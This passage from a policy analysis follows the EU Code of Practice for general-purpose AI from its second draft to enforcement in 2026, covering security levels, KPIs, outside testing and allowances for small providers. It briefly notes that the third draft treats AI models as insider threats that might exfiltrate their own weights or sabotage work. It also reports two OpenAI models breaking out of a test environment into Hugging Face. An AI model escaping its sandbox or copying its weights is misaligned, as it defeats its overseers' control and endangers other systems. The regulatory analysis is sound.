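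Two of these KPIs also set a target of zero for open-source providers of any size. KPI 10.7.1 does so for providers that release only open-source models, and KPI 10.8.2 for those that "substantially release" them.

A Measure still applies when its target is zero. Under Measure 10.7, for example, a small provider has no figure to meet but still commits to exploratory work appropriate to its size and the risk.

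The KPIs on portable evaluations, guidance and tools concern work that mainly helps other developers and researchers, so it makes sense to spare a small company. The same reasoning does not apply to exploratory research, which includes open-ended red-teaming to look for dangers in the provider's own model that nobody has thought to test for. A small company's model can have such dangers too.

The zero for open-source providers is harder to justify, because most outsiders can start studying an open model only after its release, when the provider can no longer withdraw the weights. The drafters may have included the zero because outsiders can study an open model themselves.

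Commitment 14 also required different roles depending on company size. An SME had to make one executive responsible for risk management, with enough time and staff to do the job. A larger company needed a chief risk officer or equivalent with a well-staffed risk function, and an internal audit team that reported directly to the people overseeing risk at board level. For testing, Measure 10.2 encouraged SMEs to focus on running existing open-source evaluations, while larger providers committed to trying to improve on public methods.

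Commitments 11 to 13 make no allowance for size, so a start-up has the same duties under them as Google.

### Size and risk

An allowance for size depends on what a company can afford. Suppose a company with 100 staff trains a model that can carry out attacks on power grids, while a company with 50,000 staff trains one that can do nothing new. The allowance helps the small company, although its model is the dangerous one. An allowance for risk depends on what the model can do, so it would help the large company instead.

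The second draft adjusted for risk as well. Four pairs of KPIs set a stricter target for the highest risk tiers than for lower ones:

- **Re-running evaluations every six months:** 100% of those relevant to the highest tier, 50% for lower tiers.
- **State-of-the-art evaluations:** 80% and 50%.
- **Engineering hours on elicitation:** 75% and 33% of the comparison project.
- **Monitoring after deployment:** at least three forms of monitoring for 75% of the highest-tier risks, and at least one form for 50% of lower-tier risks.

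Measure 5.1 similarly allowed a less detailed Model Report where the risk was lower. A provider could justify giving less detail by showing that its model was well behind the state of the art and substantially similar to models already on the EU market.

The draft rightly leaves provider size out of the mitigation Commitments, because an attack does the same harm whether the company behind the model is large or small. Commitment 11 adjusts for risk, but Commitment 12 sets a single security level regardless of size or risk.

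The preamble to the systemic-risk chapters describes detailed risk assessment and mitigation as particularly important where a provider "lacks relevant expertise", but the same paragraph includes a promise of simpler compliance for SMEs. These aims are in tension because new and small companies often lack expertise. The chairs partly addressed this by encouraging providers to "share the load". The targets for larger providers to share guidance and tools fit this approach, since small companies could then use tests that they could not have built.

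### How many SMEs could reach the threshold?

The second draft used the term SME without defining it. The usual EU definition, in the European Commission's *SME definition*, requires fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A company that belongs to a larger group may have to include the group's figures. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is meant to add a matching definition to the AI Act and extend some of the Act's allowances to companies that have just outgrown that definition.

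A start-up with a billion euros from investors can still qualify if it has few staff and low sales, because a company has to meet only one of the two financial limits. Such a company could afford to cross the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, a training run just above the threshold would cost around $10 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

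Few companies of that size seem to have trained a model above the threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from about a dozen developers. Most of these developers were very large companies, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance, or heavily funded laboratories such as OpenAI. Younger firms such as Mistral and Inflection were the most likely to qualify as SMEs, but only if they were still under the limits when they trained their models. The zero targets would therefore have helped a handful of companies at most, probably well-funded start-ups.

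More small companies could come under the rules by modifying someone else's model. The chairs wrote that a modifier's duties should cover only its own changes and expected the AI Office to clarify the details.

The drafters also assumed throughout the draft that there would be few models with systemic risk and few providers of them. If that proved wrong, they said, the Code might need more detailed tiers that focused on the models posing the largest risks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. One developer can release many models, so this does not mean there will be hundreds of providers. But if the threshold stays the same while the leading developers train with more and more computing power, a growing share of the models above it will be far less capable than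 the best ones. The developers of those models would benefit more from allowances based on a model's lower risk than from allowances based on a provider's small size.

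## Responses to the draft and what became of its provisions

The survey on the second draft opened on 19 December 2024, the day the draft was published, and closed at noon on 15 January 2025. It drew 336 submissions, 18 fewer than the survey on the first draft. The European Commission scheduled Working Group 3's discussion for 13 January. The chairs also held workshops with providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. Survey answers were again confidential, so only a small selection of responses is public, though this time it includes responses from model providers.

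Two industry papers are in the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* is a joint response from unnamed model providers. The other paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, has no named author.

On the day the second draft was published, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that stakeholders had only ten days to review the first draft and that the chairs handled hundreds of replies within two weeks. According to the official dates, stakeholders had two weeks and the chairs had three, but the chairs had also cited a lack of time.

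Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, found the draft both softer on industry and more prescriptive. It was softer in its outcome-based approach to mitigation and its change from "signatories will" to "signatories commit to". It was more prescriptive in its much greater detail and tighter schedules, such as a review of the Framework every six months instead of every year. Both descriptions fit the mitigation chapter, where Commitment 11 left the choice of safeguards open and Commitment 12 listed specific security controls. The third draft used "shall" instead of "commit to", and the final Code went back to "will".

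### Security: from SL3 to a goal each company sets

In their joint paper, the providers described Commitment 12 as overly prescriptive and asked the chairs to delete Measures 12.3, on stored weights, and 12.4, on access to them. They argued that existing law already protects intellectual property, including model weights. But suing after a theft does not recover a dangerous model from people who ignore courts, and Article 55 imposes a separate cybersecurity duty.

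Their narrower objections were stronger. They found the term "algorithmic insights" unclear and pointed out that storing weights on dedicated devices is a technique rather than a result. They also warned that disclosing where weights are stored would help attackers, although a company can keep a register of locations without disclosing it.

The second lobby paper called for requirements based on risk and outcomes that would leave the details to technical standards such as ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. This would let companies adopt better defences as they appear. It would also make compliance harder to check, because an inspector can see whether a company encrypts its model weights but needs test attacks and judgement to assess whether its defences would stop a criminal syndicate.

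The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee supported Measure 12.1, on general security practice, and wanted to add a plan for handling breaches.

The chairs changed the security provisions twice:

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level | SL3 | SL3 or equivalent | None; each company sets a goal |
| Listed controls | Minimum | Illustrative examples | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
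| State attackers | SL4 encouraged if the company expects them | SL4 required if the company foresees them | Included if the company expects them |
| Less capable models | No exemption | No exemption, but companies prioritise by risk | Exempt if less capable than a downloadable model |

In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs said they had adopted an outcome-based approach because of feedback about prescriptiveness. They kept SL3 but made the text stricter. The draft required SL4 for companies that foresee attacks by states, and it listed AI models among the insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. One example of a risk tier was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a state-level organisation. A company would need SL4 protection before reaching that tier, and the chairs noted that such protection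 did not yet exist.

The final Code dropped the SL3 minimum. Under Measure 6.1 of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each Signatory instead sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others it expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The chapter mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a Signatory can compare its security against in the Model Report.

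The final Code keeps the substance of Measures 12.3 and 12.4, which the providers wanted removed. It still lists a register of copies, encryption, explicit authorisation and limits on how fast data can leave. A company may replace a control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitute in its Model Report. The final Code drops dedicated storage, and its security controls no longer mention algorithmic insights. It calls for a team to handle breaches, as the second draft did, but not for the plan that the ACM committee wanted.

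The exemption covers the models for which SL3 would have been too high. But the developer of the most capable model still decides whether to count intelligence services among its expected attackers. It must show that the risk from theft is acceptable, and the AI Office has no common security level for judging its argument. Companies' own documents do not necessarily supply one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that OpenAI's safety framework gave only illustrative examples of security controls.

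### KPIs and six-monthly checks

The second lobby paper objected that the KPI on engineering hours could lock in current testing methods and discourage automation. The joint paper called re-running evaluations every six months too burdensome and proposed new evaluations only after material changes.

There is a good case for testing on a fixed schedule. In the hacking example, the model solved 56 tasks without its safeguards. If outsiders later build a tool that raises this to 70, the company has changed nothing and may not notice unless it tests again. Caroli also defended the rule that companies should put roughly as much effort into elicitation as their leading non-safety projects do. She thought this should be obvious to a responsible company, but she wanted the chairs to make clear that missing an internal deadline would not lead to a fine.

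The chairs removed every KPI in the third draft and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. Their usual reason was that the KPIs were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a KPI without achieving its purpose. They added that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers. They also wrote that some stakeholders had wrongly read the KPIs on responsibility within the company as compulsory.

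The argument that indicators can be gamed is convincing for counts of hours and for the share of evaluations that are state-of-the-art. It is weaker for a KPI such as the percentage of copies of the model weights that are protected, where a high score usually means better security. The chairs could have replaced the weak indicators with measures of how well safeguards work, but they relied on reporting instead.

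The final reporting rules require a company to test its safety mitigations under attack and to compare the model's risk when mitigations are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. The company must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the hacking example, the AI Office would see both scores, 56 and 4, and could read some of the attempts. The Code still does not specify what score is good enough.

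The chairs dropped the six-monthly evaluations in March 2025, but a narrower version returned in July. Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full new round of risk assessment. It can skip the update in three cases:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month
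- the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk

The first exception weakens the schedule, because a company that has not retested its model may assume that nothing has changed. The review of whether a company follows its own Framework became annual, the frequency the joint paper had proposed as a fallback.

### Safety mitigations and outside testing

The providers' joint paper focused its criticism of technical mitigation on security. The six safety mitigations suggested in Commitment 11 were optional, so companies had little reason to oppose them. The list grew to seven in the third draft and eight in the final Code. One addition covers tools for making groups of AI agents safer, such as ways to identify which model is acting. The other covers emerging techniques, such as making a model's written reasoning more transparent or stopping a model from undermining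 its other safeguards. The item on restricting deployment became one on staged access, which also incorporated Measure 13.3.

More importantly, the final text sets a standard for how well safety mitigations must work, which the second draft's list did not. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model, but gives no numerical threshold. The pressure includes jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and fine-tuning, meaning further training that can remove them. A company that publishes its model's weights therefore cannot rely on refusals that users can easily train away.

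Groups that wanted stricter rules focused on who checks the safeguards. According to CSIS, organisations concerned with existential risk from AI wanted outside assessment before release to be mandatory, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* gives this position some support. Between 62% and 87% of the experts it surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 98% thought they were technically feasible.

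The joint paper said outside assessment should be optional. It also called deep access for assessors "a red line", because giving outsiders a model's internals creates another way to steal the model. Safety testing that relies on this access therefore conflicts with security.

The chairs kept outside assessment in the final Code, which requires independent evaluators to test a model before release unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, the company must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators get access adequate for the task, which can include the model's internals where appropriate, and the company must protect the model accordingly.

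Rights advocates fared worse. The joint paper had called on the chairs to remove large-scale discrimination from the risks that every Signatory must treat as systemic, and the final list omits it. The four risks on that list are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A company must still look for other systemic risks, but only these four always need tiers based on what the model can do.

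appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, a response to the third draft from a Munich non-profit, called the lower priority for health, safety and fundamental rights an "unacceptable deviation" from what lawmakers expected. The providers had a practical point, since discrimination depends heavily on how another company uses a model. But protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated purposes, and difficulty of measurement is a weak reason to give them less attention.

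### Decisions to release a model

The final Code has a simpler rule than the second draft's Commitment 13. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Benefits still cannot make up for an unacceptable risk. The company still sets its own criteria, but the safety margin must now be "appropriate" rather than "considerable", as in the second draft. It must also allow for people getting around the safeguards.

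The ACM committee again asked that the Code stop using "deployment" for a provider's decision to release a model. The third draft and the final Code use "making available on the market", which is closer to the Act's vocabulary.

The third draft, published in March 2025, added a requirement that a company send the AI Office an assessment of a planned model within four weeks of notifying it that the model was in the Act's most capable class. The company would also have had to send updates if serious risks arose during development. This would have given the AI Office an early view of models that a company uses internally before release. The final Code omits the assessment and makes the Model Report due when a model reaches the market. A company may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

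### Small providers

Industry groups disagreed about special treatment for small companies. ACT, the app developers' association, asked for tiered obligations, standard templates and direct support from the AI Office in its answer to the European Commission's survey. CCIA Europe objected to treating small and large developers differently, saying legislators had already rejected the idea. That position is hard to reconcile with Article 56, which requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in size.

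The third draft dropped the separate targets for SMEs and open-source providers along with the KPIs. It instead excused SMEs from sharing testing tools and from documenting several items in the Model Report, including findings from exploratory research. The appliedAI Institute for Europe doubted that the result was "newcomer friendly", as the chairs had described it, because compliance would still take considerable money and staff. It noted that the chairs expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 well-resourced companies at any time. The institute wanted the AI Office to reconsider whether the duties were proportionate if the chapter came to cover more companies.

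The final Code extends its allowances for SMEs to small mid-cap companies, the next size up. Both groups may give less detail in their Model Reports where their size requires it, assign responsibility for risk more simply, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. As in the second draft, the Commitments on safety and security mitigations make no allowance for size.

The allowances based on risk are larger, but they may favour established companies. A model needs no outside evaluation if it is similarly safe to a reference model, but the company must know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards. The Code treats a company as having this knowledge of its own models and of any others for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A large developer can therefore compare a new model with its previous one, while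 a start-up with no earlier model would need that kind of access to another company's.

### Signatories and enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission released the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused to sign, so it has to prove in another way that it complies with the Act.

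The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explained that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It also has channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

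A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than a lack of legal powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The final Code sets no minimum security level or success rate for safeguards, so these staff have to judge each company's reasoning, which takes longer than checking a figure.

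In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform, from a test environment, as OpenAI confirmed. The incident showed why the safeguards matter during testing as well as after release. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The final Code requires measures such as sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. It also requires Signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

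The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement, while its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

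A taskforce of the Code's Signatories has discussed how to forecast dangerous capabilities and identify harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a detailed checklist for companies to use in assigning responsibility for risk, but does not cover the technical safeguards. No fine or order over a model's safeguards appears to have become public by early December 2026.
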